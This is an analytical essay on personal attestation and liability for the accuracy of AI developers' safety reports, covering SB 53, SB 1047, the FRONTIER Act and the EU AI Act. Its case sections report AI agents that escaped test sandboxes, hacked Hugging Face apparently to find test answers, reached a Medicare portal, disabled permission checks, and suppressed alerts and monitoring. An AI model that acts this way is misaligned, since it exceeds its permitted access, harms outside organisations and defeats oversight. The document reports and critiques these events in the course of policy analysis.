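# Personal attestation and liability for the accuracy of AI safety submissions

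## What is attested in an AI safety submission, and who answers for it?

Companies that build the most capable AI models test them for dangerous abilities and unsafe behaviour, and report the results to governments and the public. A safety submission is any report by a developer on a model's risks, tests or safeguards, whether the developer publishes it or sends it to an authority. The evaluation report is the part that states how the developer tested the model and what the tests found. An attestation is a signed statement by a named person that a document is accurate, or that the signer made certain checks. An attestation required by law is called a certification.

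Most people have made a personal attestation by signing a tax return. The signature gives the signer a reason to read the figures before filing and makes it harder to claim later never to have seen them, even though the figures would be the same without it.

### The documents and their readers

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires four kinds of safety submission. The Act, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers frontier developers, meaning those who have trained or begun to train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue including affiliates, have heavier duties.

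| Submission | Who owes it, and when | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI framework | Large frontier developers, with a review at least once a year | The public |
| Transparency report | All frontier developers, at or before the release of a new or substantially modified model | The public |
| Summary of risk from internal use | Large frontier developers, every three months or on another reasonable schedule | California's Office of Emergency Services, in confidence |
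| Critical safety incident report | All frontier developers, within 15 days of discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The same office; in the urgent cases, an appropriate authority such as the police |

The framework is mostly a set of promises, including how the developer will decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. The Act defines this as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as help with a weapon of mass destruction. The transparency report covers one model. Small developers need to give only basic facts, such as the release date and intended uses, while large ones must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. A developer can meet this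 duty with a system card, the long technical document that AI companies publish alongside a new model.

Very few people see the other two documents, the internal-use summary and the incident report. The summary covers risks from models the company runs on its own premises, including unreleased ones. California exempts both documents from its public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services must restrict the internal-use material to staff with a specific need to know. From 2027 the office will publish an annual account of incidents, but only in anonymised and aggregated form.

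Who reads a submission matters for its accuracy because different readers catch different errors. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, proposed sending details of training runs only to governments, and test results and incident descriptions to other developers and independent experts as well. They also listed technical competence among the things a government recipient needs. Rivals, academics and bloggers do some unpaid checking of a published system card, while the checking of a confidential summary depends on a handful of officials.

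### Four kinds of claim in one report

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of a single model, runs to more than 200 pages. The title page has a date and the company's web domain but no person's name, and the text uses "we" throughout. It makes four kinds of claims (measured facts, descriptions of method, judgments and claims of compliance), and a signature would mean something different for each.

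A measured fact is a count or a score. For example, Anthropic reports that its monitoring caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety controls, or launching further agents with permission checks disabled, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. Anyone who signed for that figure would be vouching that it matches the logs, and someone else with the logs could check it by recounting. In the same sentence, Anthropic adds that the model was trying to finish the user's task and had no independent goal, which is an interpretation that a recount would not settle.

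Readers also need to know the test conditions to understand what a reported number measures. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) gives results for the successor model, Mythos 5.2, from more than 1,800 scenarios in a sandbox, an isolated test environment. The model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of them, compared with 39% for the older Mythos 5. Anthropic had deliberately weakened the sandbox, and most of the scenarios could be solved only by escaping it.

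Descriptions of method state which version of the model the testers used, with which safeguards, and under what limits. They can be wrong in small ways that matter. Anthropic's executive summary describes Mythos 5.1 as the model with "more permissive safeguards" in biology and cybersecurity, while its section on method describes it as the model with "no safeguards". A person signing for the method would have to find out which description fits each test. Omissions are a harder problem. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for documenting published AI test results in a common form, concedes that a field with accurate but incomplete content can pass an automated check for accuracy even when the more important information is missing. It also warns that complete documentation does not prove that a test was rigorous. An attestation that every sentence is true would therefore still allow a misleading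 report, unless the signer also vouched that nothing important was missing.

The stakes are highest for judgments. Anthropic judges that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, a level it calls CB-1, but that the model falls short of CB-2, the level at which it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. It says it holds this view "with some uncertainty". No single test measures CB-2, so staff weigh many results to reach a conclusion. Staff also sometimes set a result aside. For example, on a simulated influence campaign, a variant of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored within the range associated with one of Anthropic's thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test appeared saturated (too easy to separate strong models) and used simulated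 people as targets. That classification is an opinion, and someone who checked the score and found it accurate might still disagree with it.

Other developers write in the same way. The contents list of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates the evaluations the company used to assess its risk thresholds from "additional informational assessments". *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's conclusion, worded as "we determined", that one of the two models meets the company's High threshold for AI self-improvement and the other does not.

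Anthropic's statements about Mythos 5.2 show how far a judgment can depart from the measurement behind it. One of the company's thresholds concerns whether AI has doubled the pace of its own AI research, and in the system card Anthropic said it believed that internal use of the model had not done so. thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* compares that statement with a point estimate of 1.88 times, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.62 to 2.28. Of 100 refits of the statistical model, 32 gave a value of 2 or more. A day after the release, Anthropic updated its S-1, the registration statement that a company files in the United States before selling shares to the public, to say that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, since the policy applies where the company will "observe or expect" such acceleration. thezvi argues that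 the existing model had already crossed the threshold. The figures do not prove that, because the interval includes values on both sides of 2, but they do not support a confident denial either. An employee could honestly have attested to the estimate and its interval, but attesting that the company was "below the threshold" would have required a judgment about what "expect" covers.

Wording can reduce the problem. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, which came out between those two models, Anthropic wrote that its internal measures "do not show" a sustained doubling attributable to AI. That wording is close to a measured fact, but it gives a weaker assurance. The developer also writes the threshold, so a person who attests that a model is "below the threshold" is relying on a definition that their employer can change. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, thezvi complained that Anthropic had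 used a system card to present a change in its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons as a clarification, although its own policy called the change a revision and the new wording was harder to meet.

Claims of compliance are the hardest to observe directly. Anthropic states in the Mythos 5.1 card that a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, sets out how it meets its obligations under SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. To vouch for compliance, a signer would need to interpret what the law requires and gather facts from the security, testing and legal staff, because any one person sees few of those facts first-hand.

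Plain mistakes also occur. Anthropic's changelog for its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 lists a score corrected from 70.7% to 70.6%, and a commitment about "all future models" above a certain capability changed to "all future frontier models" to match its original promise. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, the company replaced "a 1M token limit" with "an unlimited token budget" (tokens are the fragments of text that a model processes). None of these mistakes looks like an attempt to deceive, but a liability rule still has to deal with them.

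### Who is liable, and for what state of mind

When a safety submission turns out to be false, the company, a person inside it, or both can be liable. The company pays any penalty against it from its own funds, and the people who wrote or approved the false statement may lose nothing. A person held individually liable may owe money, lose the right to run a company, or go to prison.

In a civil case, a government body or an injured party sues, usually must show only that its claim is more likely true than not, and can win money or a court order. In a criminal case, a prosecutor must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. Courts can convict both companies and people but can imprison only people. SB 53 uses the mildest combination, a civil penalty against the company. It forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk (roughly, falsehoods that would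 matter to the reader's decision), with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith.

SB 53 bans lying, which is different from requiring someone to sign. Under a ban, investigators start with a false statement and trace who was responsible for it. In a 200-page document with dozens of contributors, they may find that the person who wrote the statement did not know it was false and that the person who knew never read it. A duty to sign identifies a responsible person before publication. It can also help when nobody intends to lie, because the signer has a reason to ask for the test records before signing. The two often go together, because a signer who faces no consequences for a false statement has little reason to check.

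Either instrument needs a knowledge standard, which sets out what the speaker must have known, suspected or neglected to check before being liable. These standards can be ranked from least to most strict. Suppose a man sells a used car and assures the buyer that it has never been in a crash, when it has.

- Strict liability: he answers for the false assurance even though the papers were clean and no inspection would have revealed the repair.
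- Negligence: he answers because a reasonable seller would have checked. The repair bill was in the glovebox and he never opened it.
- Recklessness: he noticed that the paint on one door did not match, suspected a crash, and gave the assurance anyway.
- Knowledge: he was driving when the car crashed.
- Wilfulness: he knew about the crash, and he also knew that the law forbade him to lie about it. Courts do not read the word the same way in every statute, but this is a common meaning in US criminal law.

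Under strict liability, the 70.7% figure in the Opus 4.6 card would be a violation unless the law covered only material errors, and careful people might refuse to sign or might sign only vague statements. An actual-knowledge standard protects people who make honest mistakes, but it also protects an executive who deliberately avoids reading the test results. Negligence and recklessness fall between these two standards. Under either, the dispute would be over what a competent signer should have checked, which is hard to define because testing methods change with every model.

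### Why readers depend on the developer's word

The California State Assembly's analysis of SB 53 describes the bill as a light-touch measure that relies on transparency for safety and accountability. Such a law is only as good as the disclosures made under it, and outsiders have few ways to check them.

The developer runs most of the tests. Anthropic, for example, states that it ran the majority of its evaluations of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in-house. The developer also holds the records. Under SB 53, it may redact published documents to protect trade secrets or security, but it must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow and keep the full version for five years. The developer also benefits from a favourable result, which can mean an earlier release or fewer restrictions on customers. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight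 Foundation Models* (2026) acknowledges that developers have incentives to present their systems favourably and may disclose selectively, and recommends outside audits as one remedy.

Kolt and colleagues call the result an information deficit between industry and government. They point out that aviation regulators can inspect new aircraft technology and that financial regulators have privileged access to new products. Officials cannot assess the risks of frontier AI themselves without comparable information.

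Outside testing has since narrowed this gap. The UK AI Security Institute, Frontier Design and METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, all tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 before its release, according to Help Net Security. But some of the METR findings that thezvi quotes relay what Anthropic reported, including that the model solves most of an internal benchmark of research tasks, each worth about a month of academic work. METR also tested an early version of the model that was stronger at AI research than the one Anthropic released.

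A signatory cannot remove all the uncertainty about how a model will behave. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion that they were being evaluated more often than any other recent Claude model did, and Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. A person could attest truthfully to every result and the model could still act differently once customers had it. Attestation addresses a narrower problem, the gap between what a developer knows and what it tells its readers. For drug applications, corporate accounts and statements to the US government, the law already makes a named person responsible for the document or exposes that person to prosecution. Would doing the same for AI evaluation reports make them more accurate, and for which claims?

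## What has been wrong in AI developers' safety reports?

Requiring a signature can only correct faults that a careful signer could have found. A safety submission can be wrong because its writers knowingly made a false statement, because nobody checked a claim, because the writers left something out or disclosed it late, or because a measurement was faulty even though everyone acted honestly. The known cases from 2025 and 2026 are spread unevenly across these causes, and some fit more than one. For each case, the test is whether a signer who made reasonable inquiries would have caught the fault. That signer would ask for the test records and the incident log, compare the company's practice with its framework, and ask the staff who ran the tests what had gone wrong.

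### Allegations of knowing deception

As of December 2026, no court or regulator is known to have found that a frontier developer knowingly lied in a safety submission. The most serious accusation comes from California, which sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

The attack began in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally stop them from doing so. According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, OpenAI had confined the models to an environment whose only link to the outside was an internal service that fetched software packages. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that service, moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access, and broke into Hugging Face, apparently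 to look for the answers to the test. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing.

The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI had assured the public that it ran such experiments under strict control and with constant oversight, and calls the company's assurances about its safeguards misleading. It also alleges that in the weeks before the attack OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks with little human direction) had already escaped. OpenAI spoke knowingly or recklessly if it ignored the signs and went on giving the assurance, but was at most negligent if it missed them. California has not yet had to prove that OpenAI did either.

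In Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singles out one company for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published since July. The reply mostly concerns what the company did after the attack and barely addresses whether the earlier assurances were true.

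Before signing a statement that OpenAI watched its experiments constantly, a careful signatory would have asked for evidence that staff would notice an escape, such as the results of a drill. That evidence would probably have been weak, since the victim noticed this escape first.

### Statements that nobody checked

Other states have made a narrower accusation about the same event. In a multistate letter of 4 August 2026, the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) alleged that OpenAI had not made sure that its supposedly sealed-off test environment was sealed off. This is an accusation of carelessness, which a duty to sign should help with most because it gives someone a reason to check. The benefit is uncertain in this case because the models escaped through a flaw that nobody knew about, and a security review requested by the signer might have missed it. The signer might have achieved more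 by asking why an isolated environment had any route to outside servers.

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed a similar problem with a simpler cause: misconfigured evaluations had let its models breach three organisations. A wrong setting is easier to find than an unknown flaw because someone can compare the settings with the intended ones before the test starts. However, the person who signs an evaluation report normally does so after the tests have finished. That is too late to prevent the breaches, and the signer would learn of them only by asking whether the logs showed outside connections.

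Both companies' failures were in how they ran a test. Such a failure leads to a false statement only when the developer describes the test environment as isolated or the testing as closely supervised. An attestation would cover only those descriptions.

One dispute over a safety report concerns GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026, about a month after SB 53 took effect. It was the first model that OpenAI rated "high" for cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework, the company's frontier AI framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that this rating committed OpenAI under the framework to adding safeguards against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities, and that OpenAI did not appear to have added them. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) explains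 that SB 53 makes such commitments binding and forbids misleading statements about compliance with them.

OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. It argued that the safeguards were necessary only when a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently for extended periods), and that this model had not shown such autonomy. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said that a statement in the model's system card was meant to clarify it. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the documents did not look ambiguous to him.

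The Midas Project relied on public documents, so a signatory inside OpenAI could have made the same comparison before the release. Someone at the company apparently did, since the system card contained the clarification. OpenAI would therefore have learned nothing new about the wording by requiring a signature, but a person who had to sign for compliance might have insisted on amending the framework first. The Midas Project argues that OpenAI should have clarified its rules before the release.

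OpenAI's claim about autonomy is harder for a signer to check. OpenAI based it on proxy evaluations, which measure something related to the ability itself, and on the judgment of internal experts. It acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. The Midas Project objected that an earlier and less capable OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. A signer could have confirmed that staff ran the proxy tests and that the experts agreed, but not that the model lacked long-range autonomy.

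The California Attorney General's Office had announced no finding on the allegation about GPT-5.3-Codex by December 2026. In February, it would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, according to Nolan. The office's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) said it was monitoring the AI industry's compliance with California laws more broadly. The title page of the office's November complaint cites the state's unfair competition and nuisance laws but not SB 53.

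### Promises too vague to break

The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute was about how to interpret a framework, and most developers' frameworks are similarly open to dispute. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted all the best practices found among the twelve would have scored 54%.

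A low score does not by itself make a framework misleading. The researchers scored what companies wrote, which may differ from what they do, and the scoring involved subjective judgment. For attestation, the frameworks' vague wording matters more than their scores. Many companies say that they "may consider" a major step such as pausing development, or will take it "as appropriate". Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. An executive could sign a statement that the company had complied with such a framework after almost any decision, and nobody could show that the statement was false. Stelling and colleagues add that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation under SB 53.

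The study also found that few companies had people to do the checking. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was 0%, and only Anthropic described such a role in detail. Seven of the twelve companies scored 0% on involving internal auditors. A chief executive would rely on the work of these officers and auditors before signing. The study predates SB 53's effective date, so the law may have changed some of this since.

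Developers sometimes admit to departing from their own frameworks. When Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy in October 2024, slightly before the period covered here, it said that it had finished one set of evaluations three days late, and that in some others it might have missed basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. Anthropic found both faults itself. A signatory could have caught the late evaluations by checking the dates before signing, but would have needed technical knowledge, or frank advice from the testers, to notice a missing technique. The missing technique is also the more serious fault, because it can make a model look less dangerous than it is.

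### Omissions and delays

Many recent complaints are about things that developers reported late or not at all. In the simplest cases in 2025, the whole document was missing when the model was released. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and published a short model card some weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July but did not publish its model card until August. Outsiders could find these gaps by looking for the document. Requiring a signature would not have helped when there was no document to sign, but a deadline does, and SB 53 has imposed one since January 2026.

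By 2026 the omissions mostly concerned incidents. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that OpenAI and other companies often disclosed agent breakouts weeks or months after they happened, and in some cases only after independent researchers had discovered them. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI learned that one of its agents had gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It reported this to Australia on 10 September, between 10 and 40 days later.

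OpenAI already knew of the Medicare incident in Australia, so no investigation was needed to uncover it. The company published a report on the Hugging Face attack on 26 August. If it had learned of the Medicare incident by then, a signatory to that report who asked for a list of similar incidents should have seen the incident on that list. But the signatory could have attested truthfully to every sentence about Hugging Face without mentioning Medicare. Only a duty to attest that the report was complete, or a separate deadline for reporting incidents, would have forced OpenAI to disclose it.

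California's lawsuit alleges a larger omission. The state says that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, the company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. The Reuters and Associated Press accounts of the suit do not give the second number, so it deserves some caution. The gap could also be innocent, since OpenAI may have discovered some incidents only recently, or may have counted minor ones for investigators that it thought too small to publish. But on 16 September it adopted a disclosure framework in which it promised to favour transparency "even when significance is uncertain", so it is harder to argue that incidents it knew about after that date were too small to publish.

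A signatory who compared the internal incident log with the public list would have noticed a difference of that size in minutes if the log was complete, but it may not have been. Associated Press reports, again from the complaint, that OpenAI said in October it had discovered that agents deployed inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. If agents had interfered with the alert log, a signatory who checked the reported count against it would have confirmed a wrong number in good faith.

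California and OpenAI also disagree about what the company has told investigators. The Attorney General's office said OpenAI had not answered its "detailed questions" about the incidents, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). In the complaint, the office says OpenAI responded to its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI had said in October that it looked forward to providing information, and that it had notified the affected organisations and published its findings, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.

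Much of this silence was probably lawful. KQED reports that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to tell the state about the Hugging Face attack, because the law's reporting duty covers incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. An executive could have truthfully certified full compliance with the reporting duty without mentioning the attack.

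### Errors in the measurement itself

Some reported results are wrong even though nobody lied, hid anything or neglected an obvious check. FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems maintained by the research group Epoch AI, and developers cite their models' scores on it. In 2026 Epoch corrected the set after finding errors in the problems. The same year, OpenAI audited SWE-bench Pro, a collection of programming tasks built by another company, and found faults in it too.

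A developer's signatory would almost certainly have missed these errors. The staff had run the published test and copied the score correctly, so the records would have matched the report. Finding the errors required solving the problems again or examining the grading programs, which is a research project. A reasonable inquiry before a product release would not include that work for every outside benchmark in a 200-page document.

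Once someone publishes a correction, however, a developer that keeps quoting the old score without a note is being careless. A signatory who asked whether each benchmark was still sound would catch this. An attestation can thus get honest errors removed sooner, though it cannot prevent them. It also cannot settle cases where a sound test gives more than one defensible result, as when METR produced three readings for one model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

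### How far the sample can be trusted

About a dozen cases are too few to show how often safety submissions are wrong, and the sample is biased by how the cases came to light. KQED noted in July 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers to have publicly disclosed containment failures. Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral, xAI and the Chinese developers had disclosed none, but may have had some. OpenAI appears in most of the cases above partly because it published reports that others could criticise and its agents attacked a company that noticed. The number of cases is therefore poor evidence that OpenAI's reports are less accurate than those of a company that publishes little.

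Later events have added cases to the sample without making it more representative. On 12 November 2026 four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists incidents including an attempt to hack a digital library at the University of New Mexico, a false report to the Philadelphia police and access to vote-count data behind a paywall in Georgia. The groups chose these examples to win a case, and the examples describe what models did rather than what companies said about those models.

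Some kinds of fault also do not appear in the public record. Outsiders can notice a missing system card or a contradiction between two published documents, but they cannot examine the confidential summaries of internal-use risk, so the absence of known errors in those summaries is almost no evidence of their accuracy. Knowingly false statements are also hard to identify from outside, because proving them takes evidence of what someone inside the company knew at the time. If California's case against OpenAI reaches the stage where the company must hand over internal records, those records could show whether its staff ignored the warning signs or missed them.

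## What do AI laws say about false safety statements?

California's SB 53 makes companies liable for false safety statements but does not require any executive to sign them. A year earlier, the governor vetoed a California bill that would have required a senior officer's signature. A federal bill introduced in July 2026 would require signatures only from outside auditors.

### What SB 53 forbids

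SB 53, as reproduced by AGORA, forbids every frontier developer from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. It also forbids large frontier developers from making such statements about whether they have carried out and complied with their frontier AI frameworks. The second ban does not cover smaller developers because the Act does not require them to have a framework.

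Both bans apply beyond official documents, so a developer could break the law in a blog post or an interview as well as in a system card. The bans only cover a limited range of subjects, though. They would apply to an understated score on a test of weapons knowledge, but normally not to an inflated score on an ordinary programming test, which has little to do with mass casualties or a billion dollars of damage.

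Both bans exempt a statement only if the developer made it in good faith and it was also reasonable under the circumstances. Suppose a company announces that its model cannot help anyone build a biological weapon, and sincerely believes this, but has not run the tests that any competent developer would run. The exception would probably not protect the statement, because it is hard to call reasonable. SB 53 therefore works much like a negligence rule, although a lot depends on how courts read "materially" and "good faith".

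SB 53's penalty section covers only large frontier developers. A smaller developer that lies about catastrophic risk breaks the law, but SB 53 sets no penalty for it. This looks deliberate, since the same section also omits smaller developers that fail to publish a transparency report or report an incident. California may still be able to sue these developers under its unfair competition law, which lets the Attorney General sue over business practices that break other laws, and SB 53's duties expressly add to existing ones.

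For a large developer, the penalty depends on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. Only the Attorney General can sue for it. A large developer has at least $500 million in annual revenue, or about $1.4 million a day, so the maximum penalty for one false statement is less than a day's revenue. The Act does not explain how to count violations when a company repeats the same false claim in several documents.

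A large developer also owes a penalty if it fails to comply with its own framework. A developer that departs from its framework and then claims to have followed it could therefore be penalized twice, but its executives would owe nothing for either violation. The Act comes closest to involving them by requiring that officers and directors receive employees' internal safety disclosures every quarter, which could later help show what they knew.

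### How the penalty fell and the exception appeared

California's ban on false statements about catastrophic risk was milder by the time it became law. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a staff analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a hearing on 16 July 2025, describes an earlier version with no good-faith exception and a civil penalty of unspecified size. The committee proposed amendments to fill in the enforcement rules and to require annual outside audits from 2030.

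Eight weeks later, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection published a second analysis under the same title, listing the concessions made to the bill's opponents. Legislators had cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, added the good-faith exception and dropped the audits. But they had also extended the ban to cover false statements about compliance with a framework. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 29 September.

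Business groups thought the lower maximum was still too high. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations complained of a $1 million fine for "a possible paperwork error". They asked for at least 60 days to correct a violation before the state could penalise it, but the Legislature did not grant this. Their complaint has some force for a late or incomplete document, but less for a false statement, because the law already covers only material ones and excuses reasonable mistakes. For example, Anthropic's misprint of 70.7% for 70.6% was too small to matter to a reader's view of catastrophic risk.

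Some less prominent deletions may have done more to weaken the ban. The July version would have required developers to describe how far outsiders could reproduce their risk assessments and to publish their assessments of risk from internal use. They would also have had to disclose how much access outside testers had before a release and what limits the developer had placed on those testers. Under the final Act, developers need only summarise the extent of outside involvement, and they send summaries of their internal-use risk assessments to a state office in confidence. Readers therefore lost several ways to notice a false statement, and the ban deters companies less if violations are harder to detect.

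### The signature SB 1047 would have required

In 2024 Senator Scott Wiener, who later wrote SB 53, proposed a much stricter bill, SB 1047. An early draft would have required developers of the largest models to certify every year that they were complying with the law. The chief technology officer or a more senior officer would have had to sign the certification under penalty of perjury and send it to a new state agency. Perjury in California carries two to four years in prison, so an executive who knowingly signed a false certification would have risked prison.

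The industry objected, and in August 2024 Wiener accepted amendments, many of which responded to Anthropic and other companies. ITPro's *Big tech is flexing its muscle to try and ‘water down’* reports that one amendment replaced the criminal penalties for perjury with civil ones.

In the version that both houses passed, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) still required the chief technology officer or a more senior officer to sign an annual statement of compliance, now addressed to the Attorney General. The statement had to describe how the officer had verified compliance and which materials the officer had reviewed. An officer who had read only a two-page summary would have had to say so or lie. This requirement is useful even without a threat of prison, because it gives an investigator a specific claim to check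 against the officer's files.

SB 1047 also gave the signer something definite to verify. Each developer had to write a safety protocol with requirements objective and detailed enough for an outsider to tell whether the company had followed them. Developers also had to designate senior staff to be responsible for compliance. SB 53 has no such precision requirement, so frameworks could be as vague as those that Stelling and colleagues scored.

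Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, objecting that it covered only the largest and most expensive models and applied strict standards even where a model was doing nothing risky. These objections were about the bill's scope, so the veto is weak evidence that he would have rejected a signature requirement in a narrower law. Neither the July 2025 version of SB 53 nor the final Act revived the signature requirement.

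### New York, Illinois and the European Union

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) credits SB 53 with inspiring similar frameworks in New York and Illinois (SB 315). The version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act) that the legislature passed in 2025 allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation of its transparency rules and up to $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to amendments that brought the text closer to SB 53 and cut the maximums to $1 million and $3 million. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

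A developer normally publishes one system card for a model rather than one for each state. As more states adopt laws like SB 53, a single false sentence could therefore lead to penalties in several of them. This would make false statements somewhat more expensive, but the company would still pay the penalties.

The European Union's AI Act relies on larger fines. The European Commission can demand documents and information from companies that provide general-purpose AI models, the category that includes frontier models. If a company intentionally or negligently supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply, the Commission can fine it up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the limit would be €300 million. Because the fine covers incomplete information, it applies to the kind of omissions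 described in many recent complaints about safety submissions. However, it applies only to answers the Commission has asked for, whereas SB 53 also covers what a company volunteers in public. A company's lawyers may answer for it, but the company remains fully responsible for what they send.

The AI Act does require a named signatory on a different kind of document, the declaration of conformity, which is a formal statement that an AI system meets the Act's requirements. Once the Act's rules for high-risk systems apply, a company that sells an AI system for a sensitive purpose, such as screening job applicants, must draw up this declaration. It must include the signatory's name and job and identify whom they signed for. European law has long required similar declarations for products such as machinery and toys.

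The company issues the declaration under its sole responsibility, so the Act requires the signer to be identified but does not make that person liable for its contents. The Act also does not require a declaration for a general-purpose model as such. A frontier developer can therefore face a large European fine over an evaluation report that names no individual as responsible for it.

### The FRONTIER Act

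The most detailed federal proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July. It borrows much of its structure from SB 53, including the definition of catastrophic risk and the requirement to publish frameworks and transparency reports, but its ban on false statements is quite different.

The FRONTIER Act would forbid a frontier developer to "knowingly make an inaccurate statement" in a transparency report, or knowingly convey a false impression there, about any subject the report must cover. This is narrower than SB 53 in two ways. It would not cover blog posts, interviews or published frameworks, and the government would have to prove that the company knew the truth. California alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped. If OpenAI missed the signs and had made its assurances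 in a transparency report, they could still violate SB 53, because a reasonable company might have noticed the signs, but they would not violate the FRONTIER Act.

To prove that a company knew a statement was false, the government usually has to find someone there who knew, and in a long report that may not be the person who wrote the statement. The bill would therefore make the government's case hardest to prove when an internal attestation would help most.

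In other respects the ban is broader than California's. It has no materiality requirement, so a knowingly wrong release date or list of supported languages would violate it. Smaller developers would face the same penalty as large ones, up to $1 million per violation, and each day that a violation continues would count separately. If a court decided that a false report violates the law for as long as it stays online, the penalty for 30 days could reach $30 million. The US Attorney General could also ask a court to order compliance, as could state attorneys general who had opted in to receive developers' confidential reports.

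The bill repeats SB 53's exception for statements made reasonably and in good faith. The exception adds little to a knowledge requirement, since few people knowingly say something inaccurate in good faith. It might still protect a deliberate simplification, such as a rounded figure or a vague description of a dangerous test.

Other documents would come under stricter standards. A very large frontier developer, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years, would have to hire an independent verification organization, which the government licenses to assess how developers manage risk. The developer would then report to the Commerce Department on the findings and on the verifier's opinion of its response. A material misrepresentation or omission in that report would bring the same $1 million daily penalty, and the text does not require the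 government to prove that the developer knew it was false or misleading. A false entry in the developer's annual registration would cost $10,000 a day. The bill does not specifically ban false statements in incident reports or summaries of internal-use risk, but a developer would send those to a federal official, and general federal law already makes some lies to the government a crime.

The bill also contains a detailed attestation, but an outsider would sign it. The senior person in charge of an assessment at the verification organization would have to certify four things:

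- the report is accurate and leaves out nothing material;
- the organization was qualified to do the work;
- it had no conflicts of interest;
- the assessment followed the government's rules.

A different auditor would check each year whether a large developer had followed its framework, and would also have to sign the results. The first item on the verifier's list would cover statements that are true but mislead readers. But the signer could vouch only for the verifier's own report. The developer's staff would know more about what the company had tested and withheld, and none of them would sign anything comparable.

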